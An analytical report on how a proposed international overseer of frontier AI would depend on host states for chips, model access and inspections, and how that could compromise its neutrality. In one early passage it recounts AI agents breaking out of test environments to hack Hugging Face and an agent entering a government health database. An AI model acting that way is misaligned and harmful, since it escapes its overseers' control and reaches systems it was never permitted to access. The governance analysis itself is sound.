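# How an international body overseeing frontier AI would depend on member states, and what that does to its neutrality

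## The proposed international body and what it would need from states

In 2026, governments, AI companies and researchers called for an international body to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. The body would set rules for that work, check whether developers and governments follow them, and report breaches. Nobody had created it by early December 2026, and no international organisation can send inspectors into AI data centres around the world. The body would have no territory or police of its own, so it would need states to let its staff in, tell it what they know and act on its findings. It would depend most on the few states where developers build most frontier AI. This dependence raises a worry about its neutrality, meaning whether it could treat similar conduct the same way in every state.

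### Models, chips and weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights by passing huge amounts of text, images and code through the model and adjusting the numbers slightly each time. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

Training a frontier model takes months on many thousands of specialised chips, which are usually called "compute" together with the data centres that house them. Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2 four years earlier. Because a model's abilities often become clear only after training, lawmakers have applied extra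 scrutiny to runs above a set number of operations. Belfield gives 10²⁶ as the usual threshold in 2024, though the European Union's AI Act starts at 10²⁵.

Compute is an attractive target for oversight because it is large, expensive and hard to hide. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the goods under the main nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An overseer could therefore concentrate on five to ten companies and on the host states, those with the relevant chips, data centres or developers on their territory. The design depends on better models continuing to need more compute. Belfield concedes that it would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms or training spread over many small sites broke that link. A finished model is also far easier to hide than the data centre that produced it.

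An overseer could learn little about what a model can do from chips, so it would also want model access, meaning permission and the technical means to test a model. This access ranges from sending the model questions, as any customer does, to examining its weights, which lets testers retrain the model or look for abilities it does not show in conversation. Developers control both kinds of access and are subject to the law of the state where they work.

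One reason to oversee frontier AI internationally is that the harm it causes can cross borders. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. Two months later, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting on 23 September that individual countries could not contain such risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

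Competition is another reason for an international body. A government that makes its developers wait for safety tests wants to know that its rivals are not skipping such tests, and it cannot easily find out by itself.

### What the proposals ask for

The literature review *International AI Institutions* found forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them under seven functions, from building scientific consensus to sharing benefits. Calls made in 2026 mostly concern a narrower set of jobs: setting standards, testing models, verifying compliance, convening states when something alarming happens, and slowing development.

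*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the text with the widest political backing, includes all of those jobs except slowing development. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched it on 21 September. Its first request, to companies, is for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. Its second, to governments and regional organisations, is for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. Its third, to United Nations member states, is to build on their existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

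That request is cautiously worded. Exploring the creation of an institution commits a government to very little. The institution could "enable" verification just by writing methods for national inspectors to use at home, without sending inspectors of its own. The request also doesn't set the thresholds or name anyone who would announce that a model had crossed one.

Twenty-two leaders signed the statement at its launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, whose developers lead the field, did not sign. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also listed the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as non-signatories on 22 September, although the statement remained open for others to join.

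The American absence was deliberate. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council a year earlier that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration's stated reasons are that international efforts tend towards "burdensome regulations" and that China's influence over them is growing. Kratsios returned to the Council in September 2026 to warn that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation reports that China takes the opposite position, but that the two governments still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. They can evidently agree that some events are dangerous even though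 they disagree about creating an institution to deal with them.

Standards and testing are the easier jobs to agree on, and they take up most of the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nine states signed it on 9 November, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, which had been missing in September, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, publication of non-sensitive findings, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control. But the declaration leaves oversight to "competent national authorities", and developers promise to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The closest the declaration comes to a new international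 body is "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reports of incidents.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, even though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was weak. That seems a fair description, though a stronger text would probably have had fewer signatories.

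Slowing development is the most demanding of the body's proposed jobs, and a leading developer has asked for it. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleague Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. They write in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They argue that commercial and national competition makes restraint hard for anyone acting alone. Their plan does not say who would decide when to slow down, or what would happen to a company or country that refused. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for a framework with a similar power.

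The fullest designs for verification come from academics, who often use the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with three tasks: developing safeguard standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and access to the benefits. The third is meant to give countries without frontier developers a reason to join. Monitoring would begin with checks that companies had published the documents they promised, then move on to remote checks of chips. In time, Belfield writes, participating states "could even allow" the agency's auditors into their data centres. A companion treaty would press countries to comply with the agency's safeguards by allowing only those that did to import the most advanced chips.

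In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a rival design that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. This would be less intrusive because the international staff would mostly examine a national regulator's work. But they would also learn less, and what they learned would depend heavily on the regulator's honesty.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that states broadly agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI, that software is intangible while uranium is not, and that the nuclear agency has failed in its own field. Belfield replies that most assessments rate the agency a success, and that training runs are as physical as anything in the nuclear industry, since a run in 2030 might draw 5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of a million people. This is a good answer for training but a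 weaker one for models that already exist, because counting chips will not recover a copy of the weights once someone has taken it.

### What exists in December 2026

Several governments run institutes that test frontier models, among them Britain's AI Security Institute. In Seoul in 2024, ten states and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and try to make their results comparable. They get most of their access to models through agreements with developers, and the network has no authority over its member states.

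The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives states a place to discuss it. The panel published a brief describing how OpenAI's agents escaped in July, but it could not have demanded the company's logs. The European Commission has stronger powers because it can evaluate models and fine their providers under the AI Act, but these powers do not cover a model that a developer trains and uses entirely outside the EU.

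None of these institutions can enter a data centre against the host government's wishes, or order a developer outside its jurisdiction to stop a training run.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks, allAfrica (2026) reports. He wanted the framework within a year and with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to press the case. On 4 December LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others had signed ten principles for responsible development. These company pledges do not create an overseer. Experience elsewhere suggests that a new body may take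 time. *International AI Institutions* observes that states have lately preferred extending existing institutions and norms to creating new ones.

### The IAEA, the OPCW and the ICC

Two arms-control agencies already oversee nuclear and chemical materials in roughly the way an AI body would oversee chips and models. A criminal court also relies on states, and more starkly, because it needs them to hand over suspects.

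The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors enter under agreements that each state has signed, and its governing board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has applied the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, overseeing the destruction of declared stockpiles and inspecting chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice.

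The International Criminal Court (ICC) opened in 2002 to try individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has no police force, so it relies on states to arrest suspects. Neither the United States nor China has joined it.

### One imagined inspection

Suppose states have signed a treaty and the oversight body is operating. Members must notify it of every training run above a set size and let independent testers examine the model before release. A case might go as follows, with the acts only a state can perform in italics.

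1. Suspicion. A whistleblower or a commercial satellite photograph could start a case without any government's help. This one starts with a gap in the figures: 60,000 advanced chips have gone to the host state, and its declared data centres account for 40,000. The body can spot the gap only because *the exporting state has handed over its sales records*.

2. Questions. The body's staff ask where the other 20,000 chips are. *The host state must answer*, and an honest answer may require it to make a private company open its books. It replies that the chips are in storage.

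3. The decision to inspect. The staff doubt the reply and want to look. In most organisations of this kind a council of members has a say, so *enough member states must vote for the inspection*, or at least refrain from blocking it. A treaty could let the director decide alone, but states would have to write it that way.

4. Entry. *The host state must issue visas, let the inspectors' equipment through customs and order the operator to open the building.* A few days' delay at this stage may matter a great deal, since an operator can stop a training run and delete its records quickly.

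5. Examination. The inspectors find the chips installed and running. They check serial numbers and send cryptographic challenges to chips picked at random, a technique that Belfield describes: a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with a run that nobody notified, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation. To judge how dangerous the run is, the inspectors also need the model. The developer has its headquarters in a third country and keeps the weights there, so *the developer's home state must permit model access*, and compel it if the company refuses.

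6. The finding. The staff can write their report unaided. If the sales records that started the case are confidential, however, *the exporting state must agree to their release*, or the body will have to accuse the host state without showing all of its evidence.

7. The penalty. The body declares a breach. *The host state must halt the run and punish the company*, and if it will not, *the exporting states must stop selling it chips*. That costs their own companies money, and each government will weigh the loss against a breach that may have done no visible harm. Against a host state whose own companies make the chips, the threat is empty.

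## What it means to depend on a state

Almost every stage of the imagined inspection depended on a decision only a government could make, but not all of those decisions gave the government as much power over the body. If the exporting state had withheld its sales records, the staff might still have got a rough count of the missing chips from other countries' customs data, but only the host state could give them visas.

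The body depends on a state when the state can withhold something the body needs to do its job and no adequate substitute exists. An adequate substitute has to meet the same need, be affordable and arrive in time. A satellite photograph of a data centre is cheap and quick to get, but it doesn't show the chips' serial numbers, so it can't replace access to the site when the body needs to check them.

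### Emerson's theory of power

This definition adapts an idea from the American sociologist Richard Emerson. Researchers had often treated power as something that a person or group simply has. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected that someone who dominates one neighbour may defer to another, so calling that person powerful means little until one adds over whom. Emerson placed power in the relationship instead. One party depends more on another the more it wants something the other can provide, and depends less the more easily it can get that thing elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. The other party's power is the amount of resistance it could overcome. For the oversight body and a state, this gives a pair of equations:

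- power of the state over the body = dependence of the body on the state
- power of the body over the state = dependence of the state on the body

Emerson calls the difference between the two a power advantage. His theory has no units and doesn't specify exactly how desire and alternatives combine, so it can't be used to measure a state's power. It does indicate what would raise or lower that power.

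Power in this sense is a potential, so it exists even when nobody uses it. A host state that has admitted every inspector for ten years could still refuse the next one, and the staff know this when they choose which sites to visit. A count of past refusals would therefore understate the body's dependence. Emerson also noticed that a weaker party may change its values so that giving way hurts less, without reducing the imbalance. Inspectors who keep meeting resistance to one kind of question might come to think such questions are unnecessary.

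Emerson drew mostly on research into small groups, though the theory was meant to cover nations too. Unlike the couples and playmates in Emerson's examples, states also write the body's rules, fund it and sit on its council. Those ties are easy to mistake for dependence.

### Consent, accountability, capture and companies

A state consents when it joins the treaty, but the body remains as dependent on it as before. A state could sign, ratify and vote for the budget, and its customs office could still hold the inspectors' equipment for three weeks. A state can also withhold consent without doing much harm. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists Australia, Italy and South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. If Italy stayed out of the treaty, the body would miss very little that it needed to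 see. South Korea is a harder case, because its companies make much of the specialised memory used in AI chips, and a body that tracked components would want their records.

Accountability means that the body answers to its members. An assembly might call in the director to explain why inspections ran over budget, and a country with no data centres could ask the toughest questions. Accountability is harder to distinguish from dependence when money is involved. Members hold the body to account when they vote on its budget, but a member that pays a quarter of that budget is exploiting the body's dependence if it hints that its next payment will depend on the contents of a certain report.

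The body is captured when it serves one member's interest instead of its mandate. Dependence can lead to capture but does not have to. Inspectors who rely on a host state for visas may still risk publishing a damning report about it. Capture can also happen without dependence, since a director who hopes for a job with a government could bury a complaint about it even if the body needed nothing from that state. Reducing dependence would not prevent this, but a rule on later employment might.

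The body would also rely on companies, because they own most of the chips and models. If a developer invites inspectors to test an unreleased model but its government forbids the test on security grounds, the body depends on the state. If the government welcomes the test but the company refuses, the body still depends on the state when the law lets the government compel the company, because the government has to decide to use that power. Otherwise, the body depends on the company. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes this last situation as the usual one: regulators mostly lack the authority to force disclosure and the computing resources to evaluate models themselves, so they rely on what developers report and on voluntary access. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act are an exception.

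It may not be obvious which government the oversight body should ask. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records separately where companies have their headquarters and where production takes place. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. Companies based in Vietnam hold one, and Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither link is enough to give a government control. This split between governments can help or hinder the oversight body. If the body wants a data centre's records, either the host state or the owner's home state may be able to order the company to produce them, so the body does not depend on one government alone. If it wants to enter the building and also examine a model whose weights the company keeps in its home state, it needs the cooperation of both governments,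 and either can refuse.

### Why states might keep the body dependent

States could make the body less dependent by treaty, giving it a large permanent staff, its own laboratories and the right to choose sites. In *Competence versus Control* (2020), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl offer a reason why states might not want to. They consider a "governor" who lacks something, such as expertise, credibility or people on the ground, and enlists an agent that has it. A competent agent is hard to control because the governor needs what it provides and cannot easily replace it. The governor can gain control through narrow mandates, small budgets and approval for every step, but the agent then cannot build up its abilities or use them freely. Governors therefore have to trade off the agent's competence against their control over it.

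Emerson's equations lead to the same conclusion, since an agent's competence makes the governor depend on it. In AI oversight, the governors are the member states. A body with its own chip specialists and the freedom to choose which sites to inspect might find the 20,000 missing chips, but it might also find something that a powerful member wants kept secret. If the body had to borrow experts from its members and ask a council before each visit, members could control it much more easily, but it would miss more.

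A state with good satellites and spies can learn something about its rivals without the body, so it loses little by keeping the body weak, while a small state that has to trust the body's reports loses a great deal if the body is weak. The states most able to limit the body are therefore likely to be those that least need it to work well.

The trade-off is only a tendency. States that trust one another can tolerate a strong agent, and a badly run organisation can be both ineffective and out of control. The same problem could also arise between the body and national regulators. If the body certified the regulators and left inspections to them, as Trager and colleagues proposed, they would be its agents, and it would struggle to control the competent ones.

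### Four states and a target of 90%

Suppose four states hold all the world's frontier compute. State A has 60%, State B has 20%, and States C and D have 10% each. To do its task, the body must be able to observe at least 90% of the total, so it can lose access to at most 10%.

If A refuses to take part, coverage falls to 40%. If B refuses, it falls to 80%. Either refusal defeats the body, so both are critical states. C or D can refuse alone and leave coverage at exactly 90%, but if both refuse, it falls to 80%.

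B has a third of A's compute but the same power to stop the body. In general, a state is critical when its share is larger than the share the body can do without, and any further compute adds nothing to its veto. Size matters, however, if a state pretends to cooperate and hides some of its compute. A would need to hide only a little over a sixth of its compute to push coverage below 90%, while B would have to hide more than half. C's position depends on D. If D leaves, the body has no slack, and C gains a veto even though its own compute hasn't changed.

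The target matters as much as the shares do:

| Coverage the body needs | States that can defeat it alone | Smallest groups that can defeat it together |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | A, B, C and D | None needed |
| 90% | A and B | C with D |
| 80% | A | B with C, or B with D |
| 40% | None | A with any other state |

If the body lowers its target from 90% to 80% of the world's frontier compute, it is free of B's veto, but B can then train large models unobserved. Escaping A's veto would mean lowering the target to 40%, which is too little for meaningful oversight. Any percentage is also a crude target. A tenth of the world's frontier compute may be enough for one dangerous training run, so C's refusal could matter even if the body met its target. How the four states would vote on the body's decisions is a separate question.

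### Where the compute and the chip factories are

Real shares are more lopsided than the imaginary ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same research. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy calculate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic cluster in Indiana.

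With a 90% target, the United States is clearly a critical state and China is borderline. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute by performance but, as 何 reports, about 18% of the chips, because it relies more on weaker chips. China would therefore be critical under a treaty that counted chips, but might not be under one that counted computing power.

Smuggling makes the answer less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. If customs records miss many of these chips, China is above the threshold. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on known clusters in May 2025, gave China 15%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) advised treating such Chinese figures as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing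 is hidden.

A body that focused mainly on the training of frontier models would need China more than these figures suggest. A chart by Dror Poleg shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. Without China, the body would see almost nothing of frontier training outside the United States.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Developers can also rent capacity in another country, so a company may train its model in a state where neither it nor the data centre's owner is based.

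Chip making depends on even fewer companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that it makes almost every leading one. TSMC's share of revenue from all contract chip making reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that the company has become more open about asserting its bargaining power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

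Like Belfield, the UN Scientific Advisory Board counts this concentration as an advantage for an overseer. But the body would have fewer alternatives if one supplier refused. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so a UN body might be unable to give membership to the place whose production records it most needed.

### What states need from the body

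The body would have power over a state to the extent that the state needed something from it in return. The most valuable thing it could offer is assurance about rivals. A government that restrains its own developers also wants other governments to believe that those developers are complying, but its rivals have good reason to doubt its word. National technical means, such as satellites, help only in part, because a satellite can show that a data centre is running but not what it is computing.

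A state might also gain legitimacy, since a clean report from a respected inspectorate could make its models easier to sell abroad. Another possible benefit is market access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which only certified developers from participating jurisdictions could use large amounts of compute, and Belfield's chip treaty works on a similar principle. Such access would matter most to countries that import their AI technology, and Chatham House says developing countries largely depend on the United States or China for theirs. The body would therefore have the most leverage over countries whose cooperation it needs least, because they host little of the activity it has to watch.

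China is a partial exception. Because Huawei is far behind Nvidia, access to foreign chips would be a real inducement. But the United States and Taiwan control that access, so the body would depend on them for this leverage. Chatham House also judges that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential weights and training processes, whatever the reward.

The United States is the hardest state for the body to influence. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that it needs little from other countries on AI governance because it could change how its companies build AI through its own laws. Leicht adds that agreements without it would mostly be a farce. The argument is persuasive if the US government doesn't want to slow its developers down. If it did want to slow them without falling behind, it would need to know what was happening in Chinese data centres, and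 American law can't provide that information. China would be unlikely to open its data centres unless the United States did the same. The body's leverage over each country would then depend on its access to the other, and would disappear if either withdrew.

Emerson identifies four ways to even out a lopsided relationship. The weaker party can want less or get what it needs elsewhere, and the stronger party can come to value the relationship more or lose its alternatives. For the oversight body, these would mean accepting lower coverage, gathering more of its own evidence, making its certificate more valuable, and getting chip suppliers to act together so that an uncertified state has nowhere else to buy. The staff could do little by themselves about any of these except gathering evidence.

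A shock could change what states want faster than any of these. Leicht expects agreements on AI to be narrow and to come after a crisis, much as the naval powers agreed to limit their fleets in 1922 only once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more ships. The deal on AI incidents that Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 fits that description. But a need that arises in a crisis can fade afterwards. Leicht's preferred model, the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, won the support of the United States, China and Russia but did not last.

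## What neutrality is, and how dependence could damage it

Neutrality here means treating similar conduct the same way in every state, during inspections, in reports and in any consequences that follow. A state that can stop the oversight body from doing its job may also be able to change how the body does it, which would make the body partial if the change favored some states over others.

Suppose developers in two states each start a training run above the treaty's limit without notifying anyone. A neutral body would be equally likely to discover either run, would describe both in the same terms and would seek the same penalty for each. It could treat them differently for a reason that would apply to any state, such as one run being ten times larger or one developer having done this before, but not because one host state has more allies on the council.

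Governments at the United Nations usually argue about this as a matter of double standards. Lewis (2025), in *International Law and State Allegations of Double Standards*, analysed more than 900 statements alleging them in the General Assembly between 2000 and late 2024. Lewis's working definition of such an allegation is a claim that similar actors or situations receive unequal treatment without a principled basis. The last condition matters most, because almost any difference in treatment comes with some reason. A former member of the UN commission that investigated atrocities in Ethiopia, writing for Afronomicslaw (2025), borrows a test from moral philosophy, under which treatment that favours one state needs a justification that would convince someone with no favourites. Choosing only some cases can pass this test. An inspectorate with thirty staff can't visit every data centre, but it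 stays neutral if it picks the largest or chooses at random.

### Independence, intent, outcomes and reputation

Independence means that the body's staff and leaders are free from instruction or pressure by any state, but it does not guarantee neutrality. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, usually attaches conditions to its loans. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (2024) followed the officials who lead IMF missions as they moved between countries, which helped to separate the official's influence from the country's circumstances. The number, scope and content of the conditions varied with the official's ideology. Officials can be biased in this way without instruction from any government. A body that takes orders can also be neutral, provided the orders are neutral. For example, a council could forbid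 the director to choose sites and require an inspection of every data centre above a certain size.

Good intentions are not enough to guarantee neutrality either. If one host state issues visas in two days and another takes two months, even a fair inspector may reach the second state after the training run has finished. Procedures can also make up for bad intentions. A director who despises a government can do it little harm if a lottery picks the sites and the analysts don't know which country their data came from.

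Neutrality does not require equal outcomes. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes how Twitter users seized on figures showing that the IAEA spent 1,356 calendar days inspecting in Iran in 2012 and only 180 in France, Europe's biggest nuclear power. One user called this bias. France is a recognised nuclear-weapon state whose agreement opens only selected facilities to inspectors, while Iran's agreement covers all its nuclear material, and the agency was investigating unanswered questions about Iran's programme. A neutral inspectorate would therefore be expected to spend more time in Iran, though the figures can't show whether 1,356 days was the right number.

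Equal outcomes can even be a sign of partiality. When the UN Human Rights Council debated whether to continue the Ethiopia inquiry, Cuba and Iran objected in the name of avoiding double standards. According to the Afronomicslaw essay, they wanted no investigations of particular countries, apart from those concerning Palestine. That policy would treat a government responsible for massacres the same as one that had done nothing.

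A body can also be neutral without being seen as neutral. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says that the agency's staff must both be impartial and look impartial. The agency issued a report on Iran on 31 May 2025, and Israel attacked Iran less than two weeks later. Rauf thinks observers may wrongly conclude that the report was the basis for the attack. The timing of the attack could damage the agency's reputation without making the report any less accurate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adds that uneven enforcement of nuclear rules has eroded the agency's perceived neutrality, although much of that enforcement is up to governments. A biased body could also have a good reputation if nobody knew about the cases it had missed. Because reputation and actual neutrality can differ, Lewis's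 900 statements show how often states complain of double standards but not how often they are right, which Lewis deliberately does not judge.

### The argument from uneven access

The argument that dependence would damage the body's neutrality has four steps:

1. The body can see and act only where states cooperate.
2. States cooperate to different degrees, and according to their interests.
3. The body's findings and penalties therefore fall unequally on equal conduct.
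4. That is a failure of neutrality, even if every inspector is fair.

The word "only" makes the first step too strong. Ethiopia's government refused to let the UN investigators into the country, but they interviewed witnesses remotely or abroad and still published several reports. Secret computing would be harder to investigate this way, because thousands of people may witness a massacre and flee, while few engineers would know about an undeclared training run and fewer could prove how large it was. The argument still works with the weaker claim that a state's cooperation makes a big difference to what the body can find out.

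Human rights diplomacy provides good evidence for the second step, and Ethiopia is again an example. The Human Rights Council created the inquiry in late 2021 by 21 votes to 15, with 11 abstentions, and renewed it a year later by 21 to 19, with 7 abstentions. Ethiopia then set up what the Afronomicslaw essay calls superficial justice processes at home. It also secured an invitation to join BRICS, which includes China and Russia, suggesting it might move closer to those powers. The European Union and other sponsors decided they wanted better relations with Ethiopia and stopped pushing for renewal. The inquiry closed in 2023, although the fighting had spread.

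Interests also affect what states accuse each other of. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) examined the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. Governments tended to criticise adversaries on sensitive issues that threatened the target's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. If an AI oversight body relied on its members to request challenge inspections, they might similarly accuse rivals of secret training runs and allies of late paperwork.

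### Ten breaches in each of two states

The third step follows unless states cooperate least where there is least to find. That is unlikely, because a state with something to hide has more reason to keep inspectors out.

Imagine an open state and a closed state that each commit ten breaches in a year. The body's coverage, meaning the share of relevant activity it can observe, is 80% in the open state and 20% in the closed one. Assume that the body detects every breach within its view and that the breaches are scattered independently of where it can look. Then:

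- expected findings = breaches × coverage
- chance of finding nothing = (1 − coverage) raised to the power of the number of breaches

| | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches committed | 10 | 10 |
| Coverage | 80% | 20% |
| Expected findings | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of finding nothing | 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million | 0.8¹⁰, about 11% |

The closed state appears to commit a quarter as many breaches as the open one, and in roughly one year out of nine it appears to commit none. It can even appear to behave better when it has behaved worse. If the open state had committed only three breaches, the body would expect to find 2.4 of them, more than the two it expects to find in the closed state. Unequal enforcement would widen the original gap. If other governments punished every breach found in the open state but only half of those found in the closed one, the open state could expect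 eight penalties and the closed state one.

With these numbers, the open state also has a reason to become less open. If it cut the body's coverage to 20%, it could expect six fewer findings while committing as many breaches as before.

It was generous to assume that the breaches were scattered independently. If the closed state put all ten in one building, and the body had a 20% chance of seeing into it, the expected number of findings would still be two. But the body would find either all ten or none, and the chance of finding none would be 80% instead of 11%. If the state could choose which fifth of its activity to show, it would presumably show a fifth with no breaches.

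The body can correct for this by dividing its findings by its coverage. Eight divided by 0.8 and two divided by 0.2 are both ten, so the two states' estimates are equal, as they should be. This works only if the body knows its coverage. If it believed it could see 40% of the closed state's activity when it could really see 20%, it would estimate five breaches instead of ten.

Coverage is hard to know because it depends on the total amount of activity, including whatever the state has hidden. For chips, the body could compare sales records with what it finds, but smuggling makes the total uncertain. Coverage is even harder to know for models because, as Rost points out, evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Testers therefore can't work out what share of a model's dangerous abilities they have found.

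Even if the body knew its coverage exactly, the corrected figure for the closed state would be rough. Each breach found there adds five to the estimate, and the estimate's standard deviation is about 6.3 breaches, compared with 1.6 for the open state. If the body finds nothing, the corrected figure is zero whatever the coverage was. The correction also can't identify culprits, so the body might be confident that eight more breaches had occurred in the closed state without knowing which companies were responsible or which runs to stop.

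The fourth step is to judge the body's neutrality by whether states face the same checks, not only by whether it applies the same rules to everything it sees. States that hide things are to blame for any imbalance that results. But states want assurance that their rivals are checked as they are, and a government that has just halted its own developer's run would take little comfort from the inspectors' good intentions.

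If neutrality is defined only by the rules, a body's dependence on states can also affect its decisions through rules that sound reasonable. The Afronomicslaw essay proposes letting the Human Rights Council consider an inquiry's prospects of success, along with the gravity of the violations, when deciding whether to open one. This is sensible for an organisation with limited money, but a government can ruin an inquiry's prospects by refusing to cooperate, so an inspectorate that applied the rule consistently would reward governments for refusing.

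### Softening in advance

Dependence can make the body partial even if no state ever refuses it anything. If the inspectors expect the closed state to reduce their access if they publish both of their findings against it, they might publish one and settle the other privately. The public record would then show eight breaches by the other state and one by the closed state, while the access log would show full cooperation.

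The inspectors might have a good argument for doing this. Publishing one finding a year for ten years exposes ten breaches, which is better than publishing two and losing access. The same reasoning would apply the following year, and the closed state would learn that the threat worked.

The European Commission, which can take governments to court for breaking European Union law, seems to have made a bargain of this sort. In *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, Kelemen and Pavone (2022) argue that it became reluctant to bring such cases because it wanted to keep governments' support for its policy proposals, and that it deliberately under-enforced the law in favor of dialogue. Critics have suspected something similar of the UN tribunal for Rwanda, which relied on the Rwandan government's help and never tried anyone from the victorious side. An AI oversight body would probably have weaker powers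 than the Commission and would need more from governments.

The World Bank is a better-measured example. In *Pleasing the Principal*, Clark and Dolan (2020) studied the reforms the Bank required of governments in return for budget loans between 2005 and 2018. When a borrower voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly more closely than usual, the Bank required fewer reforms, and these covered fewer and less demanding areas of policy.

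Clark and Dolan then looked for signs that Washington had intervened. If the United States were trading easier terms for votes, borrowers with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council should have received them, but they did not. Interviews with the Bank's leaders and staff also produced no evidence that the United States stepped in to adjust conditions. They favour the explanation that staff design programmes to suit their largest shareholder, either because they anticipate what it wants or because they largely share its worldview.

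These two explanations suggest different remedies for an AI body. If staff are anticipating pressure, reducing the body's dependence should help, but if they share a powerful member's outlook, recruiting from more countries may be more useful. Voting records also cannot establish what causes the pattern. A new government might move closer to the United States and, for its own reasons, already be carrying out the reforms that the Bank would have demanded. The pattern still matters for an oversight body because it could arise even when staff have considerable autonomy and receive no orders.

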